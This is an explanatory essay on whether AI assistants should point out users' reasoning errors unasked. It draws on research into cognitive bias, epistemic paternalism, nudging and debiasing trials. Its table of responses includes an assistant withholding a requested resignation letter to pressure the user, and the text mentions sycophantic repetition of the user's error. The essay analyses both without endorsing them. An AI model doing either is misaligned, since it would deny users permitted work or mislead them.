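# Should AI assistants correct users' reasoning errors without being asked?

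## What it means to correct an error nobody asked about

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, such as drafting a letter or working through a budget. People often bring them tasks that are based on a mistake in reasoning. An assistant makes an unasked correction when it points out such a mistake without being asked to check the user's reasoning. Whether assistants should do this depends partly on what it is acceptable to say to another person uninvited. It also depends on matters of fact: how often the corrections would be right, whether people would listen, and how listening would affect their own judgement.

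Suppose a user with no symptoms takes a screening test at a clinic and the result is positive. The result sheet describes the test as "90% accurate". The user concludes that they have a 90% chance of having the disease, decides to stop working, and asks an assistant only for a resignation letter.

The true chance is about 9%, and counting people is the easiest way to see it. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 1% of them, so 10 people, have the disease. The test catches 90% of those 10, which makes 9. It also gives a wrong positive result to 9% of the 990 healthy people, which makes about 89. So 98 people get a positive result, and 9 of the 98 are ill. The user has confused the share of ill people who test positive (90%) with the share of positive people who are ill (9%). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

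(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses these numbers to explain a positive result on a mammogram, the X-ray screen for breast cancer.

The result depends heavily on the 1% base rate. If the user had gone to a doctor with symptoms, and half the people with those symptoms had the disease, the same test would produce 450 true positives and 45 false ones per 1,000 people. The chance that the user had the disease would then be 91%, and the user's figure would be nearly right, but only by luck. Someone who sees only a request for a letter may not know whether the user had symptoms.

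Medical professionals make this mistake too. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave a similar puzzle to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test caught every case and cleared 95% of healthy people. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that a person with a positive result was ill was 95%, while the correct answer is 2%.

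### Errors, facts, judgements and values

A reasoning error is a conclusion that does not follow from the person's own evidence and aims, so an assistant that corrects one is holding the user only to the user's own standard. Small changes to the letter example would make it a different kind of case.

Suppose the user believes that the disease has no treatment, when a cheap one exists. Resigning may follow logically from this false belief, and the user lacks information. Or suppose the user knows the chance is 9% and thinks that anyone facing such a risk should tell their employer straight away. This is a contested judgement, on which sensible people with the same evidence disagree. Or suppose the user knows the chance is 9% but wants to leave anyway, because even a small chance of a short life makes them want to spend this year with their children. Few people would resign at those odds, but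 the user's reasoning contains no error, because it follows from an unusual value. The assistant receives the same request for a resignation letter in each case, and can tell the cases apart only by the reasons the user happens to mention.

False facts and bad reasoning can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk of breast cancer. The practitioners put her chance of cancer at 5% before a mammogram, when the medical evidence says 0.2–0.3%. After a positive result, their median estimate was 50%, against 3–9% in the evidence. Morgan and colleagues trace most of the overestimates in their survey to wrong starting figures like this one. Someone who starts at 5% and reasons correctly will end up near 50%, an answer that looks like the letter-writer's mistake. That person needs the right starting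 number, and a lecture on probability would do little to help.

### The biases by name

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to make a certain kind of reasoning error. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) describe the core of the idea as irrelevant information unduly influencing what people believe or do. They note that Wikipedia lists more than 200 such biases, but four are enough for the question here.

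The letter-writer's mistake is base-rate neglect. They focus on the evidence about the particular case (a positive test) and ignore how common the thing is to begin with (1%).

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of money, time or effort that a person has already spent on it and cannot get back. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, and then found that both fell on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the trip they expected to enjoy less. Arkes and Blumer also asked people whether an airline company should spend money on a plane that was slower and less economical than a rival's. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 people voted to finish it. When it had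 spent nothing, 10 of 60 voted to build it. To test the effect with real money, Arkes and Blumer gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price used more tickets over the first five plays (4.1 on average, against 3.3), but the difference disappeared over the last five.

Some psychologists doubt that what looks like a reasoning error always is one. Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018) point out in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* that the word "bias" already assumes a standard from which people depart, and they would rather judge a choice by whether it serves the chooser's goals. In their experiment, 106 people could win money using either a solution they had worked out themselves or another one with better odds. Most stuck with their own. Domeier and colleagues interpret this as serving a need to feel competent, in which case the participants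 gave up some chance of winning for something else they wanted. Anyone who corrects a stranger may likewise overlook goals the stranger hasn't stated. But the needs in this account work largely unconsciously, and if every unconscious need counts as an aim, almost any mistake can be called a success. It seems better to go by the aims people would recognise as their own if someone suggested them, and to accept that an assistant will sometimes have to guess what these are.

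Confirmation bias, as Nickerson (1998) describes it in *Confirmation Bias*, is looking for evidence, or interpreting it, in a way that favours what one already believes. The letter-writer who now takes every headache for a symptom and skims past the paragraph on false positives is showing this bias. An assistant can make it worse. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use such advice, warns that an AI adviser built to cater to someone's preferences may end up repeating their own opinions back to them.

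The last of the four is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. *The bias blind spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates and other travellers at an airport. Some participants rated themselves as better than average, read how that bias could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States and again found a large gap between how people rated themselves and others, of about one standard deviation.

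Because of the blind spot, people rarely suspect their own reasoning, and so they rarely ask for it to be checked. The missing request is therefore weak evidence that a user would not want to know about an error. The same findings also give reason to doubt that general remarks will help, since a user who is told that people tend to misread test results may believe it only of other people.

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a cognitive bias. It can work by training people beforehand, by prompting them at the moment of decision (for instance, to think of reasons why the opposite might be true), or by changing how the choice is presented. Feufel and colleagues tested both training and presentation on 577 medical students. Before any teaching, 36% solved a probability puzzle stated in percentages and 68% solved one stated in counts of people. After an hour's training in turning percentages into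 counts, those figures rose to 64% and 89%. One puzzle was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about a choir, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap between 36% and 68%. Still, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reports a similar result in the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*. In a group of 150 gynaecologists, 21% understood what a positive screening result meant before a one-hour lecture that used counts, and 87% did afterwards.

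An unasked correction tries to reduce a bias while the user is making a decision. Unlike the user, the medical students and gynaecologists in these lessons knew they were in a class.

### What the assistant could do about the letter

The assistant has more choices than speaking up or keeping quiet.

| Response | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Silence | "Here is your letter, with a month's notice." |
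| Flag after the work | "The letter is above. Before you send it, you may want to check the 90%: most positive results on a test like this come from healthy people." |
| Asking first | "Shall I go straight to the letter, or would you like me to look at the reasoning behind it as well?" |
| Socratic prompting | "If 1,000 people took this test, how many of them would be ill, and how many would get a positive result?" |
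| Correction before the work | "Your chance of having the disease is nearer 9% than 90%, and I'll explain why before I draft the letter." |
| Withholding the work | "I won't write this letter until you have had a second test." |

When an assistant flags an error, it completes the task, adds a short note about the error, and leaves the decision to the user. Asking first means offering to examine the reasoning before saying what seems wrong with it. The offer is less neutral than it looks, because a user who reads it will suspect a problem. Socratic prompting uses questions to lead the user to the error, so it requires the most effort from someone who only wanted, say, a letter written. Withholding help is different in kind from the other approaches because the assistant uses its help to pressure the user.

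An assistant that doesn't correct a mistake can still avoid repeating it. If it drafts a resignation letter that says only "I am resigning for health reasons", it neither corrects nor repeats the user's mistake. Writing "as I have a 90% chance of serious illness" would repeat the mistake to an employer, which is closer to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

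Researchers who test AI models on flawed requests mostly consider only a few kinds of response. *MMPCBench* (2026), a set of test questions for models that handle both images and text, sorts responses into proactive correction, clarification and refusal. *Mis-prompt* (2025) has the model point out the error in a question and then suggest a better one. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proposes that a model check the input before it answers, objects or asks for clarification.

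In tests like these, the flaw is typically in the question itself and prevents a good answer. One example in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* gives three performance figures for a classifier that cannot all be true of the same data, so any calculation from them is worthless. But an assistant can write an excellent resignation letter without addressing the 90%. A model could therefore be very good at spotting impossible questions and still be inconsistent about whether it raises the 90%.

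### What each side stands to lose

The first reason to speak up is the size of the loss. The user is about to give up an income, perhaps for good, over a risk that is a tenth of what they think. A second test might settle the matter within weeks. The assistant may be the only reader of the letter before the employer, and reading a note about the error would take the user a few seconds. Most people would feel badly let down if they later found out that a knowledgeable helper had noticed the mistake and said nothing.

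One argument against correcting the user is that they asked for a letter. They may have already discussed the matter with a doctor, or have reasons they chose not to mention. They may be frightened and not want to go through the arithmetic. The assistant may also be wrong. The 9% figure, for example, would be too low for someone who took the test because they had symptoms. Correcting that person's sound reasoning could persuade them not to worry when they are in fact sick.

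People do not reliably catch such mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to fix the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotating data is very different from deciding whether to resign, and people may well resist a machine's opinion about their own lives more than they would a suggested label. The report also raises the concern that this kind of reliance discourages active reasoning and checking, and so weakens people's judgement over time. If that holds for corrections as well, an assistant that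 corrects every error could make its users worse at finding errors themselves.

An assistant that is unusually sensitive to risk could nudge millions of people in the same direction, whereas a friend like that influences only a few. That is harmless for the arithmetic of the screening test, since everyone with the same evidence should get 9%. But people differ on whether 9% is a good enough reason to leave a job, and an assistant that starts by correcting the number can easily slide into advising the user on whether to resign.

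## The philosophical arguments about autonomy, paternalism and candour

A user who asks for a resignation letter and gets a lesson on false positives could fairly complain of paternalism. Paternalism means limiting people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Jackson's *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?* gives the example of hiding the cake from a spouse on a new diet. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether telling people things they did not ask to hear counts as epistemic paternalism.

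### Whether a correction is paternalism at all

The debate began with a 1991 paper by Alvin Goldman about withholding evidence from people. As Jackson reports the idea, someone who controls the evidence on a question may sometimes withhold part of it if doing so makes another person more likely to believe the truth. Judges do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury that would probably give them too much weight.

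Goldman's account of paternalism does not strictly cover either explaining the 9% or noticing the mistake and keeping quiet. Explaining it gives the user evidence, which is the reverse of paternalism on this account. Keeping quiet does withhold evidence, but nobody could expect this to make the user's belief more accurate.

Jackson thinks this leaves out too much, because people can also improve someone's beliefs by telling them things against their wishes. A friend might give away the end of a film, or a doctor might announce a diagnosis the patient had asked not to hear. Jackson ends up favouring a definition in which a person interferes intentionally and significantly with someone's inquiry, without their consent and for the sake of their knowledge or beliefs. The word "significantly" matters most for assistants. Jackson's scale starts at the harmless end with a talkative neighbour who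 shares facts nobody asked about, then moves to handing someone a pamphlet, picking facts to lead them to a conclusion, and finally brainwashing and threats. Jackson doubts that the neighbour is paternalistic at all.

The table applies the three conditions to the possible responses to the letter. It adds one response, steering by framing, in which the assistant supplies two drafts and puts a request for sick leave above the resignation because the user may take the first one they see.

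| Response | Significant interference? | Without consent? | To improve beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No | Yes | No |
| Flag after the work | No, it adds a reason the user can ignore | Yes | Yes |
| Asking first | No | No, if the assistant accepts the answer | Yes |
| Socratic prompting | Only if the letter has to wait for an answer | Yes | Yes |
| Correction before the work | Slight, since the user has to read past it | Yes | Yes |
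| Steering by framing | Probably, since it works best unnoticed | Yes | No, it aims at the choice |
| Withholding the work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is a better estimate |

Withholding the letter until the user has had a second test can meet all three conditions. Reordering the drafts also interferes without consent, but it is ordinary paternalism because the user would still believe the 90% figure. The flag doesn't meet the first condition, because the user still has the letter and every option they had before, plus one more reason to consider.

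Some philosophers use "interference" more broadly. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, counts disclosing information as a way of interfering with an inquiry. Pang (2024), in *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology*, applies the word even to a lecturer who recommends a book to students puzzling over social inequality. If that is interference, so is most conversation, and calling something interference is no longer an objection to it. Bullock's cases are more persuasive because the people in them would rather not have the information. If the letter-writer had added "please don't discuss the test", even a short note about the test would be real interference.

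The consent condition also needs care, because Bullock requires only that the person interfering consult the other person beforehand. Jackson points out that somebody can consult you, hear you say no, and go ahead anyway. An assistant could offer to look at the user's reasoning, be told "just the letter, please", and still explain Bayes' rule. By Bullock's wording this would not be paternalism, which seems wrong, because asking first respects the user only if the assistant accepts the answer.

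What counts as consent is less clear. Jackson suggests that students may consent to the books on a course by enrolling in it. Users who turn on a setting that invites corrections may also consent to being corrected, although they may not have been thinking of corrections about a disease that frightens them. A user who merely opens an assistant and types has agreed to much less.

The third condition raises a different problem, because people seldom try to improve someone's beliefs purely for the sake of the beliefs. A judge keeps evidence from a jury mainly so that the guilty are convicted and the innocent go free, and an assistant would mention the 9% mainly because of the job. Jackson concludes that epistemic paternalism hardly ever happens if only pure motives count, and that it differs little from ordinary paternalism if mixed motives count. In the case of the letter, this mostly affects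 what the note is called. A user who resents the note will resent it either way, and the assistant's designers still need a reason for including it.

### The case for stepping in

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues in his 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* that people are sometimes justified in imposing help with reasoning on others. His reason is that people are prone to biases and overconfident about their ability to avoid them, so those who need help are unlikely to look for it or to make good use of it when it is available.

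*Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) gives an example of the kind of measure this supports. Kate and Jerry are shortlisting job applicants. Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women and would probably deny it, so she gives him CVs with the personal details removed. Jerry's judgement improves whether or not he admits to the bias.

The evidence for the bias blind spot supports Ahlstrom-Vij's starting point. But it supports blind CVs better than it supports flags, because the same overconfidence that kept users from asking may lead them to dismiss a flag. By itself, the argument supports stronger measures than correction, such as withholding the letter. Anyone who wants to stop at flags needs another reason, such as respect for the user's right to decide.

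Ahlstrom-Vij does set limits. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describes one of them as a burden of proof, which requires the person interfering to have good grounds to think that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs. This is hard to meet for a system with millions of users. An assistant that answers every letter like this one with "your chance is nearer 9%" will mislead the users who had symptoms. A flag can avoid this by stating its assumption ("if you had no symptoms when you took the test").

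Joshi raises a related problem in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. Improving one belief can disturb others, because what a person should believe depends on all their evidence together, and pieces of evidence interact. Joshi concludes that a paternalist has to know an unusual amount before interfering. The letter-writer who learns that most positive results are false alarms might remember this as a fact about tests in general and, a year later, with symptoms, dismiss a positive result that is 91% likely to be right. A correction that explains why the base rate matters is less likely to cause this mistake than one that only gives the number.

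### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock asks why it is good for someone to have truer beliefs. She considers two answers and argues that both create problems for the epistemic paternalist.

If true beliefs are good because they help people's lives go well, then epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism that works through beliefs. Its defenders must also accept interference that makes people's beliefs less accurate when that would help them more. Bullock's examples include placebos, which rely on deceiving the patient, and inflated self-esteem, which may protect people from depression. An assistant built on this principle alone would correct one user and flatter another, depending on what seemed likely to help them.

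Bullock argues that even if true beliefs are good in themselves, they are not good enough to justify overriding personal sovereignty, the claim to decide for oneself in matters that mainly concern oneself. She imagines playing physics lectures to someone asleep, so that they absorb quantum mechanics without noticing. The sleeper has no interest in physics, and the knowledge will never affect their life. Most people would say that the sleeper has been wronged, because their sovereignty outweighs the gain in knowledge.

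The first half of the dilemma barely weakens the case for flagging the 90%. The error matters because of the job, and someone who defends the flag can accept that. They still need a reason to rule out useful lies. Bullock is right that concern for wellbeing cannot provide one. But a commitment to honesty can, and an assistant's designers may adopt that commitment for reasons other than wellbeing.

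The second half is a better guide to small errors. Suppose a user asks for help with a poem about a roulette wheel and mentions that red is "due" after a run of black. If the user never gambles, the only benefit of a correction is one more true belief. Even so, the correction is mainly tiresome, and a sentence about roulette is a much smaller intrusion than putting headphones on a sleeper. Jackson observes that simply giving someone a book on quantum mechanics is also much less clearly wrong.

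Bullock thinks other considerations can sometimes override sovereignty. In one of her cases Daphne, who is pregnant, believes her child may have up to a one in four chance of Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited illness. Her doctor has a test result that rules it out. Daphne no longer wants to know the result, but she is growing more anxious. Bullock thinks the benefits of telling her most likely outweigh the harm.

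Bullock uses Daphne's case to challenge another of Ahlstrom-Vij's limits, which forbids interference whenever there is any reason against it apart from its effect on beliefs. Bullock says there is always such a reason, because interference always takes away some of the person's sovereignty, so we have to weigh the benefits and harms. If they favour telling Daphne, they should favour telling the letter-writer, who is also more worried than the evidence warrants and never asked not to be told. However, the doctor has Daphne's own result, while the assistant has only a base rate that may not apply to this user.

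Croce tries to answer Bullock by redefining autonomy. If autonomy is a territory that nobody else may enter, no interference is ever justified. Croce instead treats it as a matter of degree, requiring good judgement as well as freedom from interference. His main example is Sarah, who grew up in a village where everyone believed that the CIA was behind various atrocities. She asks her friend Mary not to talk about the subject, but Mary invites her to dinner and presents the counterevidence anyway. Croce thinks Mary is justified, even if Sarah ends up unhappier, because Sarah can now direct her own thinking. On this account, lectures for sleepers remain unjustified because they do nothing for the sleeper's autonomy.

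This reply is attractive in Sarah's case but risky as a rule for assistants. Nearly everyone has some bias they cannot see. If a bias makes people less autonomous, and lower autonomy weakens their claim to be left alone, then an assistant could override almost any user's request to drop a subject. Croce concedes part of this problem, acknowledging that it becomes hard to distinguish competent adults from people who need others to guide their inquiry. Unlike an assistant, Mary also knows Sarah well and has only one friend to consider. It would be safer to let an assistant raise a matter once, if the user has not ruled it out, and require it to treat a refusal as final.

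A person's sovereignty protects their errors from interference only in matters that mainly concern them. Croce notes that even if Kate had no right to interfere for Jerry's sake, she might have a right to do so for the sake of the applicants, who are entitled to a fair assessment. The same reasoning applies when a doctor misreads a screening result and asks an assistant to draft the letter to the patient. The doctor's right to reason badly about their own life doesn't cover this error, and an assistant that stayed silent would spare the doctor a correction but leave the patient misinformed.

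### What a helper doesn't know about the person

Simpson objects to epistemic paternalism on practical grounds, arguing that helping someone's inquiry without consulting them is often ineffective because the helper doesn't know enough about them.

The helper also doesn't know what the person is interested in. Simpson tells readers in a footnote that 60,817 people attended an Australian football match in 1998. The figure is correct, but almost none of them benefit from knowing it. Interests also change during an inquiry. Suppose a woman in a library is looking for books on the Vietnam War, and a well-read stranger hides the least reliable one before she reaches the shelf. This may have helped her, but she might have been developing an interest in something that book covers well, and he could have found out by asking.

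A person's temperament also matters. People have limited time and attention, which they can use to gather new information or to work through what they already have. A good chess coach notices when a pupil is in no state to learn another opening and sets puzzles instead, though the pupil often knows this better than the coach. Simpson points out that putting information in front of someone nudges them towards an inquiry they may not want to begin then.

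For the letter, this is a stronger objection to a long explanation than to a brief note. The user has already shown an interest in their chance of being ill by basing a decision on it. They may still be too frightened to follow a calculation tonight, but a two-line note lets them choose when to return to it. Simpson's argument is stronger when the error is incidental, as in the roulette poem, or when the user is still working something out and would find the answer alone.

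Simpson's argument depends on how hard it is to learn about people's interests. Simpson worries that nobody can find out, user by user, what everyone online wants to know. But an assistant is already talking to each of its users, so it can ask them briefly, and earlier conversations may show that a user likes to have mistakes pointed out. The argument therefore gives designers a stronger reason to let assistants consult users than to keep assistants quiet.

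### Nudges, boosts and plain information

A nudge changes what people are likely to choose without removing any option or making one much more costly. An employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out is nudging them. A boost improves people's ability to reason and leaves the choice to them. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff draw this contrast in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). Putting the sick-leave draft first is a nudge. Teaching the user to turn percentages into counts of people is a boost, and they could still use it at their next test.

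Most people feel that nudges are somewhat disrespectful, but it is hard to say why, since nudges don't force anyone and don't need to deceive. *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) offers an explanation. It divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation, which is living in line with one's deep commitments. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon. If the owner of his cafeteria moves the bacon away from eye level, Enoch can still take it and is more likely to live as he means to, so both parts of his autonomy are intact.

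Enoch argues that full autonomy also requires a person to live by their commitments *because* the choice was theirs. Similarly, an archer who hits the target by luck has achieved less than one who hits it through skill. In the cafeteria, a good explanation of why the customer skipped the bacon has to include the owner's trick.

Enoch argues that telling someone a dish contains bacon doesn't harm their autonomy, even if they avoid the dish as a result. The information enters their reasoning rather than bypassing it, and their choice is explained by the fact itself, not by how they were told. If the manner of telling also helps explain the choice, it does harm their autonomy. In his example, an employer gives staff good reasons to save for retirement, but uses a deep voice because people trust deep voices, so the staff are partly persuaded and partly nudged.

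By this standard, a plainly worded flag is information, but it becomes a nudge to the extent that the user gives in to its confident tone or to the feeling that a computer must be right about numbers. How large the effect is, and how much of it comes from the reason rather than the delivery, are empirical questions. Enoch holds that the more strongly a nudge works, the more it harms autonomy. Some researchers have found no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If they are right, the philosophical worry about nudges is smaller than it looks.

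Enoch thinks that even a harmful nudge may not be wrong, depending on what the people involved owe each other. Someone who waits until after a good dinner, when their partner is easier to persuade, to discuss where to go on holiday may be letting the partner down. A supermarket owes its customers less. An assistant that people treat as working for them seems closer to the partner, which is a reason to limit it to plain information and openly declared nudges.

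In a companion draft, Enoch distinguishes thinking for oneself from deciding for oneself. It can make sense to choose your own romantic partner even if your mother would choose better. But if you know that a colleague is better than you at mathematics, it makes no sense to stick to your view of a theorem just because it is yours. The aim in forming a belief is to get it right, so it makes sense to rely on whichever method is more likely to do that.

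So the letter-writer loses nothing worth having by accepting the 9% from a source they have good reason to trust, as long as they still make the decision about the job themselves. Enoch adds, however, that a life of always deferring to better judges seems to lack something, even though each act of deference may be sensible. If heavy use of assistants leads to such a life, many helpful corrections could together leave people worse off even though no single correction did.

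The value of a true belief may also depend on how someone comes by it. Duncan Pritchard argues in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (2013) that philosophers should consider the special value of states of mind other than true belief, such as understanding. The user who reads "9%" has a true belief, but the user who counts the sick and healthy people out of 1,000 can also see why it is true, and could work out what would change if they had symptoms. This is the best philosophical reason for an assistant to ask a question rather than state the answer, provided that the user has the patience.

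### Nudging by AI, and silence as a choice

Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle, so refusing AI help could leave them ineffective. But they may end up with what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life" if they let AI frame their decisions.

Koralus thinks nudging becomes more dangerous when AI assistants do it at scale. People can see and argue about a warning label that a government puts on every bottle of cola, but nudges that differ for each user are hard to complain about because nobody shares the experience. An assistant may also influence most of a person's decisions, whereas a pension default affects only one. Finally, every nudge relies on somebody's view of how the world works. If millions of people make decisions with the help of the same view, fewer of them will try the alternatives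 that would show where it is mistaken.

These arguments are strongest against framing that a company or government controls centrally, and much weaker against correcting arithmetic. They also apply to how an assistant chooses which errors to mention. If assistants all warned people about resigning rashly but never about staying too long in a bad job, they would push many users in the same direction. Experiments are needed to establish whether assistants actually make people's views more alike.

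Koralus proposes instead an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure the student faces the important questions on a subject, without trying to win them over. The student may still disagree with the tutor, but should not hold a view only because they never considered an obvious difficulty with it. Koralus argues that if the student changes their mind in this way, the change is their own, even though someone else raised the question.

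Questions can also manipulate people, as Koralus acknowledges. For example, a hungry person in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables, which they would choose after careful thought. The delivery app asks whether they have seen what is most popular in their area, and they order that instead for fear of missing out. An assistant could similarly manipulate the letter-writer by asking, "Are you sure you want to throw away your career?" The question about 1,000 people is better because it helps the user test a belief by their own standards. A company that chooses the questions for millions of users still has central influence over them, which is why Koralus wants users to own and configure their assistants.

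Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, would reject the suggestion that the respectful course is to write the letter and say nothing. According to Koralus, Sunstein argues that nudging is inevitable because people always choose within some arrangement of options, and he doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act makes sense. Koralus replies that a free society needs the distinction, because a liberal government has to leave alone many things it could stop. He adds that calling every circumstance "choice architecture" is like calling the Amazon rainforest a garden.

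That answer works well for citizens who want the government to leave them alone, but less well for an adviser whom someone has already asked for help. If an accountant notices that a client has added up a column wrongly, but files the return anyway because the client only asked for filing, the accountant has not simply stayed out of the client's affairs. The client relied on the accountant, who could foresee that staying silent would do harm. An assistant that drafts the resignation letter is in much the same position.

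This argument for candour (volunteering what one knows when it matters to the other person) shows that designers have to defend choosing silence just as they would have to defend speaking up, but not that speaking up is better. That depends on whether the assistant is better informed about the case than the user. The assistant has only one sentence about a test to go on, while the accountant can see the whole column of figures.

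When an assistant regularly points out errors, users will probably also assume that a plan it doesn't criticise is sound. If the assistant comments only on errors in arithmetic, say, or only when a lot of money is at stake, its users need to know that, or they will take its silence for approval.

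## Psychology's trials of debiasing

Pointing out an error only helps if people reason better afterwards. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether they do, usually by teaching people about a bias and then giving them problems that tend to trigger it. The first results were discouraging.

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, ran eight experiments on how much confidence people have in their own judgements. Nearly everyone was overconfident, even when warned that the tasks were difficult. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested intensive training. In one experiment, people made 200 probability estimates in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after each one. They learned a lot, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

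Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982) reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it. Psychologists who have since had better results still call this period a "rocky start". Training often helped people with the kind of problem they had practised but not with new kinds, unless the training was as long as a statistics course or people knew they were taking a test.

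In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein noted that few methods reduced overconfidence, and that those that did may have worked only by showing people which way to move their confidence ratings. An overconfident person who has learned to write 70% instead of 90% gets a better score without having a better sense of what they know.

### Considering the opposite

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become overconfident by looking for reasons that support their chosen answer and ignoring reasons against it. So they asked participants to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing one.

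*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) made this a more general strategy. One experiment looked at how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other at how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In each, the researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to consider the opposite. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who reads a study showing that it deters murder might ask how good the study would look if it had found no deterrence. The researchers also tried materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

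The researchers attributed several biases to the same failure to think of possibilities that conflict with what one currently believes. A request to be fair doesn't bring those possibilities to mind. And because of the bias blind spot, most people think they are already being fair, so they can follow the instruction by carrying on as before. They can consider the opposite without admitting to a bias. The participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers, because the request to be fair made what the researchers wanted more obvious but worked less well.

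The strategy also works on experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts working in a real-world setting were less affected by a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it. In a second study, the researchers found that the two effects were additive, so the anchor still influenced people's estimates even as the counterarguments moved them in the opposite direction.

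### A detective game and a video

A research agency of the American intelligence services later funded a new attempt at training. An official report had found that analysts discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because it contradicted what they already believed. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a detective game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and how to counter them. The game also put players in situations that brought out the biases, told them how biased their decisions had been, and gave them practice problems.

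Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments in Pittsburgh, each with its own game and video, covering six biases in all. In the first, 243 people completed the training session, and 238 did in the second. About 80% of them took another test online 8 or 12 weeks later.

The table shows how much each bias fell, measured by Cohen's *d*. *d* is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 between a trained and an untrained group means the average trained person does better than 79% of untrained people.

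| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
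| Social projection (assuming that others think and feel as you do) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The game generally reduced bias more than the video did, except for anchoring and, after 12 weeks, representativeness. But the video was better at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, people who had just watched it averaged 69 out of 100 on a test of this skill, and people who had played the game averaged 59. So people can get better at naming a bias without improving as much at avoiding it. An assistant that tells the letter-writer "this is base-rate neglect" may therefore help less than one that shows them where the healthy people with positive results come from.

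These effects are probably overestimated. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores and had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating similar tests. In a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, people who had watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, although the games reduced bias more. The values of *d* also may not be comparable with those from other trials. Where Morewedge and colleagues report the underlying statistics, the values come from dividing the average change by how much individual changes varied. This makes an effect look larger if most people keep roughly the same rank between tests.

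### Whether training carries over

Training is useful outside the laboratory only if its effects last (retention) and people apply what they learned to different problems in different settings (transfer). Transfer is harder to test, because people who know they are being tested for bias will be on their guard.

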